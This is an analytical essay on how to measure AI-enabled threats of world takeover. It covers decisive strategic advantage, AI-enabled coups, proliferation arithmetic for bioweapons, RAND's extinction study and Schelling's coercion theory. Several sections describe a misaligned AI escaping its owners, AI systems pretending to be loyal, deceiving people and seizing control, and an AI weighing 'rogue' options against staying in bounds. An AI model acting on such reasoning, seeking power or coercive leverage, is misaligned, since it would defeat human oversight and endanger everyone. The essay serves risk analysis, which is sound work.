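# Measuring the scale of AI-enabled threats of world takeover

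## What takeover means and what can be measured about it

An AI-enabled takeover is an event in which one actor, either people using AI or an AI acting for itself, gains control over the world that others cannot reverse. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay that surveys the idea's history, starts with the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on until humans were far behind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what such a machine, or its owner, might then be able to do to everyone else.

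Nobody has ever taken over the world, so researchers measuring the threat have no past cases to count, as they would for earthquakes or epidemics. Instead, they measure things that would make a takeover possible, such as the damage one actor could do or the size of one country's lead, and argue about how well each measure tracks takeover itself. Some of that argument comes from people using the same words for different events.

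### Takeover, catastrophe and extinction

Takeover is about who is in control. Catastrophe and extinction are about what happens to people, and authors set the bar for "catastrophe" in quite different places. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, asks for serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, ask for harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population, which today would be some 800 million people, and from which humanity can eventually recover. Their historical examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million. (That was roughly three to five percent of the people then alive, so the flu passes their own bar only if the sick count along with the dead.)

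Extinction means that no humans are left. "Existential catastrophe" is a wider term that means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith (2021) takes it from the philosopher Toby Ord in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Extinction would destroy that potential, but so might a bad regime that nobody could ever remove, and Grey and Segerie count such a regime as an existential risk.

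Two invented cases show how much takeover and catastrophe can differ. Suppose someone releases an engineered virus that kills 400 million people. Hospitals fail and trade collapses, but two years later the same governments are in office, their armies still obey them, and the person who released the virus is in prison. This is a catastrophe by Sotala's measure, but not a takeover. Now suppose the president of the country with the best AI replaces its soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only her, then uses her lead to make every other government accept permanent limits, all without anyone dying. This is a takeover, and it may also be an existential catastrophe, depending on what she does with her power, but a measure that counts deaths would score it at zero.

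The categories can also overlap. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that AI systems which disempowered humanity in pursuit of their own goals would probably end up causing its extinction. Many people find this too pessimistic. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They still list misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in as separate risks. An attack that killed everyone, including whoever or whatever launched it, would cause extinction but leave nobody in charge.

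In the comments under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one participant says that by a plot to take over the world most people mean a violent, or at least illegal, one, and he limits his objections to that kind. Another replies that people should also worry about other kinds, such as takeover by persuasion. Sotala likewise describes a "gradual takeover", in which companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems because doing so benefits them, until they depend on those systems. If takeover means gaining control that others cannot reverse, how it is gained doesn't matter, and the second participant is right. But that definition leaves out the case where power passes to thousands of AI systems that serve different owners and never act together, because humans have then lost control without any single actor gaining it.

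### Who might attempt it

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, starts with no territory or army, and its owner can switch it off. It therefore most urgently needs freedom to act. It might escape, but Sotala also lists other possibilities. Its owners might release it for profit, out of ideology or in desperation, or it might formally remain an adviser to a company whose staff no longer dare to reject its advice. It would not need anyone's consent to rule, and once machines could run the power plants and chip factories it depends on, it might not need living people either.

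An AI system would also need a reason to attempt a takeover. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith compares a system's best "rogue" option with its best non-rogue option. The comparison depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, what the system would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be for it, and how well its goals would fare if it stayed within bounds. If a system could take over easily and by many routes, most of these considerations would matter little, and even a mild preference for power would be enough. A weaker system would have to weigh them, but competition could still push it to gamble. Sotala points out that an AI with rivals close behind might act despite a low chance of success, because waiting would lower that chance further.

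The second kind of actor is a small group of people, or one person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, think the most likely candidates are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and senior military officials. These people already have offices, money and legal authority, but not enough other people willing to cooperate. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and any of these can refuse, so the group needs AI systems that can do their work and will stay loyal to the group. Unlike a misaligned AI, it also needs a world that humans can live in.

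Davidson and colleagues describe only briefly how a group could go from seizing one country to taking over the world. The group would first seize the country that leads in AI, which is currently the United States and could later be China. It would then stop other countries from building powerful AI, field weapons that upset the strategic balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, or sustain faster economic growth than every other country. *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that announced their report, presents a coup in the leading country as perhaps the best strategy for taking over the world.

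A state already has soldiers, tax revenue and territory, but it faces other states, some of which have nuclear weapons. According to Barnett and Scher, a US government project to dominate AI development would have to keep its lead, keep the technology away from terrorists, avoid a war, keep its own systems under control, stop its own officials from using the project to seize power, and find a way to turn better AI into a decisive advantage over other actors. Failure at almost any of these would undo the rest.

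Whether an actor could take over the world depends a lot on what kind of actor it is, as an argument about the years when only the United States had atomic bombs shows. In the comments on Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader suggests that the US could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another doubts it, because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its land, army and industry to Germany in 1941–42. Grace finds the suggestion plausible for the country as a whole, but thinks any small group inside it would have had a hard time doing the same.

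A single event can involve more than one of these kinds of actor. For example, a general might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal to him. Davidson and colleagues expect such a coup could well succeed until the systems took power for themselves.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the position from which an actor could succeed at takeover a decisive strategic advantage. His 2014 definition, which Carlsmith quotes, says an AI is in this position when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Later writers also apply the term to companies and governments. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to the actor's situation, so a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

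"Complete world domination" is hard to test for, so *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses a narrower definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, without help, stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop its own, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. The author reasons that AI will probably improve over months or years rather than hours, so several projects will advance at the same time, and an actor that can halt the others while continuing its own work will eventually dominate them, even if it conquers no one at first.

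Bostrom separated the ability to dominate from the willingness to do it, but the narrower definition requires both. Whether a weapon gives a decisive advantage therefore depends on who holds it. The essay's example is a biological weapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might accept that outcome, but no democracy would. Eisenhower refused to start a preventive war in the early Cold War because of the number of dead, and under this definition his refusal would presumably count against an American advantage, regardless of what the bombers could have done. An actor could also gain a decisive advantage without violence. For example, a treaty that put advanced AI under one international project, with harsh penalties for countries that broke away, would give the advantage to the project's joint leadership.

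Including a government's will as well as its ability makes the definition more realistic but harder to use. An election or a coup can change a government's will in a day without changing its arsenal, so an assessment of ability alone is more stable. The ability part of the definition also has a gap, because a country that can no longer develop new weapons may still have its old ones, including nuclear missiles on submarines. The essay deals with this separately by requiring that any real advantage include some way to defeat the victim's power to retaliate.

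Sotala's companion term for the lower bar is "major strategic advantage", which an actor has when it can put human society at risk of a catastrophe as he defines it. An AI might reach that level, act too early, kill hundreds of millions of people and still fail to take over.

### What "scale" can refer to

Someone who calls one threat larger than another may mean any of six things. The table shows how each applies to the two invented cases.

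| Dimension | Pandemic, governments survive | Bloodless, permanent seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Hundreds of millions | None |
| Share of power that everyone else loses | Little | Nearly all |
| Permanence | Societies recover | Nobody can undo it |
| Geographic reach | Worldwide | One country, then worldwide |
| Number of actors capable of it | Possibly many, if AI spreads expert skill | Very few |
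| Warning time | Perhaps none before the first patients | Years if the automation is open, none if the loyalties are secret |

Deaths are the easiest to count, and legal and company thresholds for AI harm rely on them and on financial losses. But deaths are a poor guide to the other rows. Permanence and reach are connected, because a regime that controls only one country has neighbours who might one day remove it. Davidson and colleagues argue that rulers with complete global dominance could lock in their control by using AI systems that preserve their goals indefinitely. If they lacked that dominance, outsiders could prevent the lock-in, unless treaties bound those outsiders not to interfere.

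The number of capable actors matters even when the worst outcome stays the same. Sotala observes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal can already start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. The world has lived with this partly because so few people are in that position. If AI let thousands of people cause comparable damage, each attack might do no more harm, but an attack would be far more likely.

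Warning time is not a settled measure, because "breakout time" has two meanings. Barnett and Scher use it for how long a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities, probably in breach of an agreement. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses it for how long someone would need to hold a superintelligent system to win, and the author asks whether a rogue employee could do it in a few hours. The essay also distinguishes capabilities that work when everyone knows about them, as nuclear weapons do, from those that work only in secret. An actor with a secret capability gives no warning and cannot bargain with it, so the actor can benefit from it only by using it.

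### Four measures, and where their users part

Unilateral destructive capacity is the harm one actor could do without anyone else's consent or help. Leverage is what an actor can make others concede by threatening harm. Military superiority is how far an actor outmatches all its rivals, and its highest level is decisive strategic advantage. The minimum coalition is the smallest number of people whose cooperation a seizure of power requires. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, predicts that the coalition needed for targeted political disruption will shrink considerably once other developers match that model's hacking abilities. None of these four quantities is a probability of takeover, which some researchers estimate separately.

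People who rely on different measures disagree most about whether the power to destroy brings control. If it does, the first measure is a fair proxy for the others, and anyone who can kill enough people can rule the rest. The EA Forum's entry suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, because a ruler may also have to be safe from every existing and future attack. But an openly held weapon can make opponents back down even if it is never used, which gives its holder some control, at least while the threat lasts.

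They also disagree about whether a lead would last. Davidson and colleagues expect that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Carlsmith finds it plausible that fast enough progress would give the first superintelligent system a decisive advantage, but not obvious, since other projects' systems would also be improving quickly and slightly weaker AIs would already be working on defence. Leaked secrets would shorten a lead further. If leads fade within months, military superiority measured today is weak evidence of who could rule permanently.

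In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that all the coup risks they describe depend on AI far more advanced than what existed then. About a year later, the Mythos post already expressed worry about small groups using AI to attack important digital infrastructure at a politically opportune moment. Both can be right, because disrupting a government's networks for a week is much easier than replacing its army.

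## Measuring by what one actor could destroy alone

The main reason to measure unilateral destructive capacity is that someone who wants only to destroy needs nobody's agreement, whereas someone who wants to rule needs people or machines to carry out orders for years. An attack can succeed even if every survivor hates the attacker. The measure also applies equally to very different attackers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news summary from a week when Anthropic researchers were publicly warning about extinction, sorts experts' worries into two broad paths, in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. How many people a given weapon could kill matters on both paths, and that number doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI initiated the attack.

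Researchers can also study the question one technology at a time. They know roughly how many nuclear warheads exist, can model fallout, and have death tolls from past plagues. Nobody has comparable data or models for estimating how many generals would obey an AI.

### Cheaper AI and more attackers

The measure is more interesting if actors beyond a few governments could do serious damage. In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Felix Choussat expects more actors to gain that ability as AI gets cheaper. He divides what a weapon requires into expertise and physical materials, and AI can replace only the expertise. A nuclear weapon would still take enriched material and heavy industry, so AI does little to bring one within a small group's reach. Biological weapons worry him more because they mostly require expertise. He thinks even human-level assistance could let some non-state groups acquire weapons of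 mass destruction.

Choussat's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had plenty of money and was determined to get such weapons, but it understood its materials poorly, and its attempts at biological weapons failed. Choussat thinks better technical help would have made its weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people, so even a thousandfold increase would mean about 13,000 deaths. That would be one of the worst terrorist attacks in history, but still far below the ten million deaths that Sotala requires for a catastrophe. Killing millions would take a disease that spreads by itself, which Choussat says is technically much harder, though he expects AI to make up much of the difference.

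One cult's failure is weak evidence for this because it doesn't show whether the cult lacked knowledge that an AI could have written down or practical skill that takes years of laboratory work to acquire. Trials that give novices AI help with biology are the obvious way to find out.

A reader of the essay hopes that companies would not release AI systems that can create weapons. Choussat replies that voluntary release isn't his main worry. Training a system with a given ability gets cheaper as methods improve, so many others will later be able to afford what only the largest developers can today. He compares this to cryptography, which governments once controlled and which spread when computing became cheap. The developer wouldn't have to be aiming at weapons either, since a system built for medical research could pick up dangerous skills.

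In a comment on the sequel, *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, another reader objects that general-purpose AI could also greatly improve security and sabotage other nations' attempts to build powerful systems. Destructive ability might then stay limited to a few actors. But an actor able to hold back everyone else's AI projects would be close to a decisive strategic advantage, so less proliferation would come with a greater risk of takeover.

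### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most general version of the worry about proliferation doesn't depend on AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). He hypothesises that the urn also contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

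More exactly, the hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives this condition three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
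- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything as bad. Today 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion people, more than a hundred times Sotala's threshold. Bostrom chose a level short of extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic countermeasures, and he thinks people who dislike surveillance or world government might accept them to avoid losses this large.

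Bostrom's central thought experiment is a world where anyone can easily make a nuclear bomb from common materials. One person with one bomb could destroy a city but not a civilisation, and building and delivering hundreds of bombs without getting caught would still be very hard. Bostrom thinks civilisation would fall anyway, because hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. However cruel or self-defeating an act is, a small fraction of people will almost always choose it, out of hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity.

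Keeping the discovery secret would not help for long. In the thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard, who in reality conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tries to persuade colleagues not to publish. To persuade them he has to explain why, and each explanation spreads the secret. Even if they all kept quiet, scientists elsewhere would make the same discovery.

Destructiveness and ease of use can therefore substitute for each other. Bostrom imagines a bomb of a few kilotons that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities would probably survive in that world, although a well-funded terrorist group would be much more dangerous than before. Then he keeps the five people and the year but replaces the bomb with a disease that could kill billions after a single release. Now only one group has to succeed, and he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years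 unless the semi-anarchic condition has ended. Ranking two technologies therefore requires knowing both how much one actor could destroy and how many such actors there are.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Nuclear history gives Hanson some support. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom would answer that this was partly luck, because fissile material happens to be hard to produce and nothing guarantees a similar bottleneck for the next technology.

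He thinks civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to have a general ability to survive black balls that put mass destruction in everyone's hands. Whoever ran that system would have much of what a world ruler needs. So the spread of destructive power could make a takeover more likely even if no attacker gained any power, because frightened people might give power to someone who promised to protect them.

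### The arithmetic of proliferation

Suppose N people are able to carry out some kind of attack, and each of them does so in a given year with probability q. If they act independently, the chance that none of them attacks is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one attack in the year is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues quoted an estimate that about 30,000 people were able to create new pathogens. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 3 percent a year. If AI raised the number of able people to 3 million, that chance would rise to about 95 percent. The expected number of attacks, which is the number of able people times each person's chance of attacking, would go from one every 33 years to three every year.

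The 30,000 is somebody's estimate, but the one in a million is invented. Here is how the yearly chance changes with both numbers:

| Yearly chance that an able person attacks (q) | 30,000 people | 300,000 people | 3 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 1 in a million | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

A tenfold mistake about q changes the answer as much as a tenfold change in the number of able people. The historical record can rule out only the higher values of q. Suppose 30,000 people had been able to attack for ten years and none had done it. If q were one in 100,000, the chance of this would be only about 5 percent, so q would probably be lower than that. But a decade without attacks would be 74 percent likely if q were one in a million, and almost certain if it were one in a hundred million. Both of these lower values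 fit the record, yet with 3 million able people, one in a million implies a 95 percent chance of an attack each year, while one in a hundred million implies 3 percent.

Attacks can also fail, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks did. If only one attack in ten succeeded, the 95 percent would drop to 26 percent.

The assumption of independence is harder to fix. Wars and ideologies affect many people at once, so attacks would probably come in clusters. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody wants to attack, and that in the tenth year each of the 3 million people able to attack does so with probability one in 100,000. The average q is still one in a million, so there are still three attacks a year on average. But the chance of any attack in a randomly chosen year is now 10 percent instead of 95 percent, and about thirty attacks occur in the bad year.

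Bostrom also mentions imitation. After one nuclear attack by an individual, people everywhere would have the idea in mind. Imitation doesn't change the chance of the first attack, but it increases the number that follow. But governments would presumably respond by restricting access and watching people more closely, which would lower both N and q.

The effect of clustering depends on the weapon. If one release can kill billions, only the first success matters, so for a given average q the simple formula overstates the danger when attacks cluster. But clustering increases the danger when devastation takes hundreds of separate attacks, as with the easy bombs, because police and hospitals would have to deal with many attacks at once.

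Multiplying N while holding q constant also assumes that the newcomers resemble the people who already have the ability. Most of the 30,000 have spent years in laboratories, and have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice strange behaviour. Among 3 million people who got the ability through AI, some would have sought it because they meant to use it, and their q could be much higher. AI developers might keep some of those people out by screening users, but only until the ability became available without screening.

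The same formula shows why weapons held by states need different treatment. If q is one in a million, the yearly chance that any of the nine nuclear-armed states launches a first strike is below one in 100,000. If q is 1 percent, the chance is almost 9 percent. Both values of q are again invented. Bostrom puts this case in a separate class of vulnerability, in which ordinary leaders, not just a disturbed minority, have strong reasons to attack. His example is a world where whichever side strikes first survives nearly unharmed. Surveillance of individuals would not reduce that danger, but a technology that protected each side's ability to retaliate might reduce it a lot. The formula also leaves out harm that nobody chooses, such as a laboratory accident or the combined emissions of billions of people.

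### RAND's study of extinction

The calculations so far have covered how often attacks might happen. RAND, an American research organisation, studied how bad one could get in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the report's lead author, later described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American.

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician, starting from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. They then tried to disprove this. They defined extinction as the death of every human, not the collapse of society, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try. They examined three technologies.

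Nuclear weapons didn't meet the bar, because the team expected some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The team also considered that AI might lead to nuclear use by being built into a government's decisions, helping to deceive the people who decide, or gaining control without authorisation. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This finding applies to existing arsenals. On a panel that The Debrief covered, another RAND researcher, Geist, agreed that today's weapons probably couldn't cause extinction, but said that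 a country could apparently build an arsenal that plausibly would if it wanted to.

Vermeer's team couldn't determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reducing 8.2 billion people to 5,000 would mean killing all but about one in 1.6 million. He thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, and that AI could help it spread quickly worldwide. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and something would then have to find and kill them.

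Geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet, gave the most alarming result. Ordinary climate change, even if AI accelerated it, would leave humans somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce every year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". An attacker would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale and hide this from international monitoring for a long time. The report also says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

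In all three cases, the AI would need to have the objective of causing extinction and control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also need to persuade or deceive people into helping, avoid detection until it was too late to stop it, and keep running without human maintainers. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these conditions were missing. Vermeer nevertheless finds it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets them all, perhaps unintentionally. He concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and would not happen by accident in any of these scenarios, but that "it is not absurd" to say AI could do it. He opposes halting AI development on these grounds, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the dangerous gases, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research.

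This finding is less reassuring than the phrase "immensely hard" suggests. The hypothesis was that no scenario exists, so a single good one is enough to refute it, and the team found one strong candidate and another that it couldn't exclude. The team also concedes that a capable attacker might combine methods, so that no single method would have to reach everyone, and that the survivors of a collapse could die out in a later natural disaster. The report covers only three technologies, and leaves out, for instance, mirror bacteria, which worry Choussat. These are a hypothetical form of life that might spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance, and scientists who once hoped to study them now say nobody should create them.

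Some of the numbers may also be wrong. Bostrom recalls the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. American scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 megatons because an ingredient they had expected to contribute nothing supplied much of the energy. The test revealed their mistake, but nobody can run a similar test to check estimates about human extinction.

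The bigger problem for anyone worried about catastrophe or takeover is that RAND's study set its threshold so high that an attack leaving only 800,000 people alive would count as a failure.

### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that raises public awareness of such risks, objected to the study soon after it appeared. It argued that actors who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction, if it wanted to, by any method and over any length of time. It could order one part of the population to kill another, as human rulers have done in past genocides without advanced technology.

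The Observatory also asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to RAND's three methods, and doubted that people could predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. One reader of the reply defended RAND, arguing that the study had a deliberately narrow scope and that even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools for killing on that scale.

That defence works for the question RAND asked. If an AI tries to kill everyone by direct attack while humans still govern the world, the obstacles in the report are real, and nothing about Rotterdam removes them. But the study's title refers to extinction risk from AI in general, and the objection seriously weakens the study as an answer to that broader question. An AI that already governed would have much less need to hide its actions. It would already control the factories and the launchers. It could take its time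 searching for isolated communities, and it could keep people alive to maintain its machines until other machines took over. Of the four capabilities on RAND's list, only the wish to cause extinction would be as hard to come by as before. The other three are needed mostly to kill everyone quickly while a functioning civilisation fights back, so the difficulty of doing that is weak evidence of how likely extinction is once humans have lost control.

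The objection also assumes that the AI can gain control, which is the hardest step and one that RAND did not study. Rotterdam is weak evidence that gaining control would take few deaths. The bombers were supporting an army that had already invaded the country, and the figure of 0.01 percent leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting. The Dutch also had a commander who could surrender for nearly everyone at once, and the world has no equivalent. Their government carried on from London and the occupation ended after five years, so Germany never had irreversible control. The Dutch surrendered less because of the 1,150 deaths than because the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next.

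## Measuring by what an actor could gain by threatening to use weapons

The German threat to bomb Utrecht is an example of leverage, or winning concessions by threats. It helped make the Dutch surrender, but a count of deaths would score it at zero because the bombers never went to Utrecht.

The case for measuring leverage is that an actor can threaten people with the same weapon again and again. Suppose a group has a pathogen that could kill 100 million people. If it convinces governments that it would release the pathogen, it can demand money this year and a change in the law next year, and still have the pathogen. Releasing it would leave the group with nothing to bargain with, and the survivors would hunt the group down. A measure based on deaths counts only the release, which the group may never want.

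In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion. A country uses brute force when it takes what it wants, and coercion when it makes someone hand it over for fear of pain. Unlike brute force, which works when a country uses it, the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. Denmark was almost unharmed in the Second World War by European standards, but the threat of violence still made the Danes submit. Schelling adds that brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration. Ruling needs a lot of collaboration, because rulers depend on living people to pay taxes and run power stations.

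Leverage also differs from military strength because one side's power to hurt usually doesn't cancel the other's. A small group that could never win a war against a superpower might still be able to hurt it badly.

### Deterrence and compellence

In the book's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling separates deterrence (a threat meant to stop someone from acting) from compellence (a threat meant to make someone act or give something up). A driver who parks across a road deters other drivers because they must decide whether to crash into his car. To compel someone else to move a parked car, he has to drive at it too fast to stop and hope its owner gets out of the way.

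Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. It needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance, but the deadline has to leave enough time to comply. A demand to "go back" is also less clear than a demand to "stop", because it doesn't specify how far. Giving in is more visible too, since a state that withdraws its missiles after an ultimatum has obviously backed down, while a state that was deterred from invading its neighbour can claim that it never meant to.

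Very destructive weapons are often better suited to deterrence than to compellence. A deterrent threat can be far more harmful than what it protects is worth, because nobody suffers the harm if the threat works. Compellence often means starting the punishment and continuing until the target gives in, so the actor has to be able to bear the punishment and stop it. Schelling gives the example of someone who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves. Nobody believes him until he throws it, and by then he has already done the damage.

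An attack that cuts off a city's electricity but can be reversed might therefore be more useful for compellence than a weapon that kills millions. Leverage may not require a weapon. In June 1945, when French troops were occupying a valley in northern Italy against American wishes, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until they left. The troops then withdrew. A company or an AI system that ran services a government couldn't do without might have similar leverage.

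Most of what a world ruler would want from other countries requires compellence, but deterrence could still help with a takeover by other means. A group that had seized one country would at first need foreign governments only to stay out, and a weapon too blunt to make them obey could be enough to keep them out.

### How much a target will concede

Schelling writes that coercion is possible only when doing what the actor wants costs the victim less than the pain the actor can cause. Adding probabilities makes this more exact. Let

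- L be the target's loss if the actor carries out the threat,
- p be the chance the target gives to that if it refuses,
- s be the chance that it suffers L even after conceding, and
- C be the cost of conceding.

If the target refuses, its expected loss is p × L. If it concedes, it pays C for certain and still has a chance s of losing L, so its expected loss is C + s × L. It concedes only if the second amount is smaller, which means

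C < (p − s) × L

Suppose 100 stands for everything the target values. If L = 30, p = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the target will concede at most (0.5 − 0.1) × 30, or 12. The table shows how this limit changes with L, p and s, using invented values.

| L | p | s | Most the target will concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 24 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4 |

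In the last row, an actor threatens to destroy everything, but the target hardly believes the threat. This yields a third as much as the smaller but more believable threat in the first row, so ranking actors by the harm they could do may put them in the wrong order.

Suppose the actor demands permanent control of the country, and the target would lose 60 by conceding. With L = 30, the demand fails even if the actor is certain to carry out its threat, because the target would lose only 30 by refusing. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.1, L would have to be more than 150 for the demand to succeed, but the scale ends at 100. So an actor with a weapon that could devastate part of a country might be able to extract money or a change of policy, but not permanent control.

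All of these quantities are the target's own estimates, so p is low if the target doesn't believe the threat, even if the actor fully intends to carry it out. C includes the humiliation of giving in and any encouragement this gives to other blackmailers. The inequality also treats the target as one decision-maker that minimises its expected loss, but a frightened government might concede more than its expected loss to avoid a small chance of disaster. A government's decision-makers may also be in bunkers while others suffer. Schelling notes that coercing a government may require a change in which people or factions hold power, as happened in Japan in 1945.

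A target also can't concede something it is unable to deliver. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* recounts that Schelling advised a senior Pentagon official on the 1965 bombing of North Vietnam, and presumes that his theories helped shape the official's expectations. The bombing didn't make North Vietnam give up the war. Schelling's own book, published during the bombing, raises the possibility that neither government knew how much control the North had over the guerrillas in the South.

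The inequality also shows that the proliferation discussed earlier reduces each actor's leverage. Suppose there is a chance r that someone else inflicts the same loss, whatever the target concedes to one actor, and that the loss can happen only once. Both p and s rise, but the gap between them shrinks to (p − s) × (1 − r). If r is 0.5, the limit in the first row falls from 12 to 6. If thousands of people could start a pandemic, the world would be much more dangerous, but each of them would have less leverage because conceding to one wouldn't protect the target from the rest.

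### A series of small demands

An actor who can't get 60 at once might ask for 10 six times. Each time, a target in the first row's situation compares an expected loss of 15 if it refuses with 13 if it concedes (10 for the concession and 3 for the remaining risk). If it treats each demand as the last, it concedes six times and gives away twice what it would have conceded to a completely certain threat.

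Schelling describes a similar method, "salami tactics", using the example of a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and eventually his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. An extortionist makes threats rather than evading them as the child does, but in both cases the other side judges each step separately.

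A target that expects another demand to follow may refuse one that it would have accepted as the only demand. Suppose it expects only two demands, each of 10. If it concedes the first, it will also concede the second, because its expected loss at that point is 13 if it concedes and 15 if it refuses. Conceding the first therefore leads to a total expected loss of 10 + 13 = 23, compared with 15 for refusing at the start, so it refuses. This assumes that the actor responds to a refusal by either carrying out the threat or dropping it, which settles the matter.

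To prevent that refusal, the actor has to convince the target that there won't be another demand. Schelling calls this the problem of the "second mile". Someone who says he won't shoot if his opponent moves back a mile also has to promise not to ask for another, and he has little to prove it with unless he has a long record of keeping his word. An AI system or a group that has just acquired its weapon would have no such record.

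A series of demands could still work against a target that wants time. For example, a government that expects to have a vaccine in a year might sensibly meet the first demand and refuse the next. A series could also work if the target doesn't realise the demands are connected, for instance because they look like ordinary business requests or go to different governments. But some concessions make the next demand harder to refuse, as when a country raises its own L by giving up its air defences.

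### Credibility and assurance

An actor can raise p by making it hard for itself to back down. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, lists three ways to do this. The actor can reduce its own freedom of action, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it and can no longer retreat. It can change the future payoffs, as a president does by announcing a threat on television, which would make backing down embarrassing. It can also manipulate risk, for example by sending ships close to a rival's ships, where a clash might start that neither government ordered.

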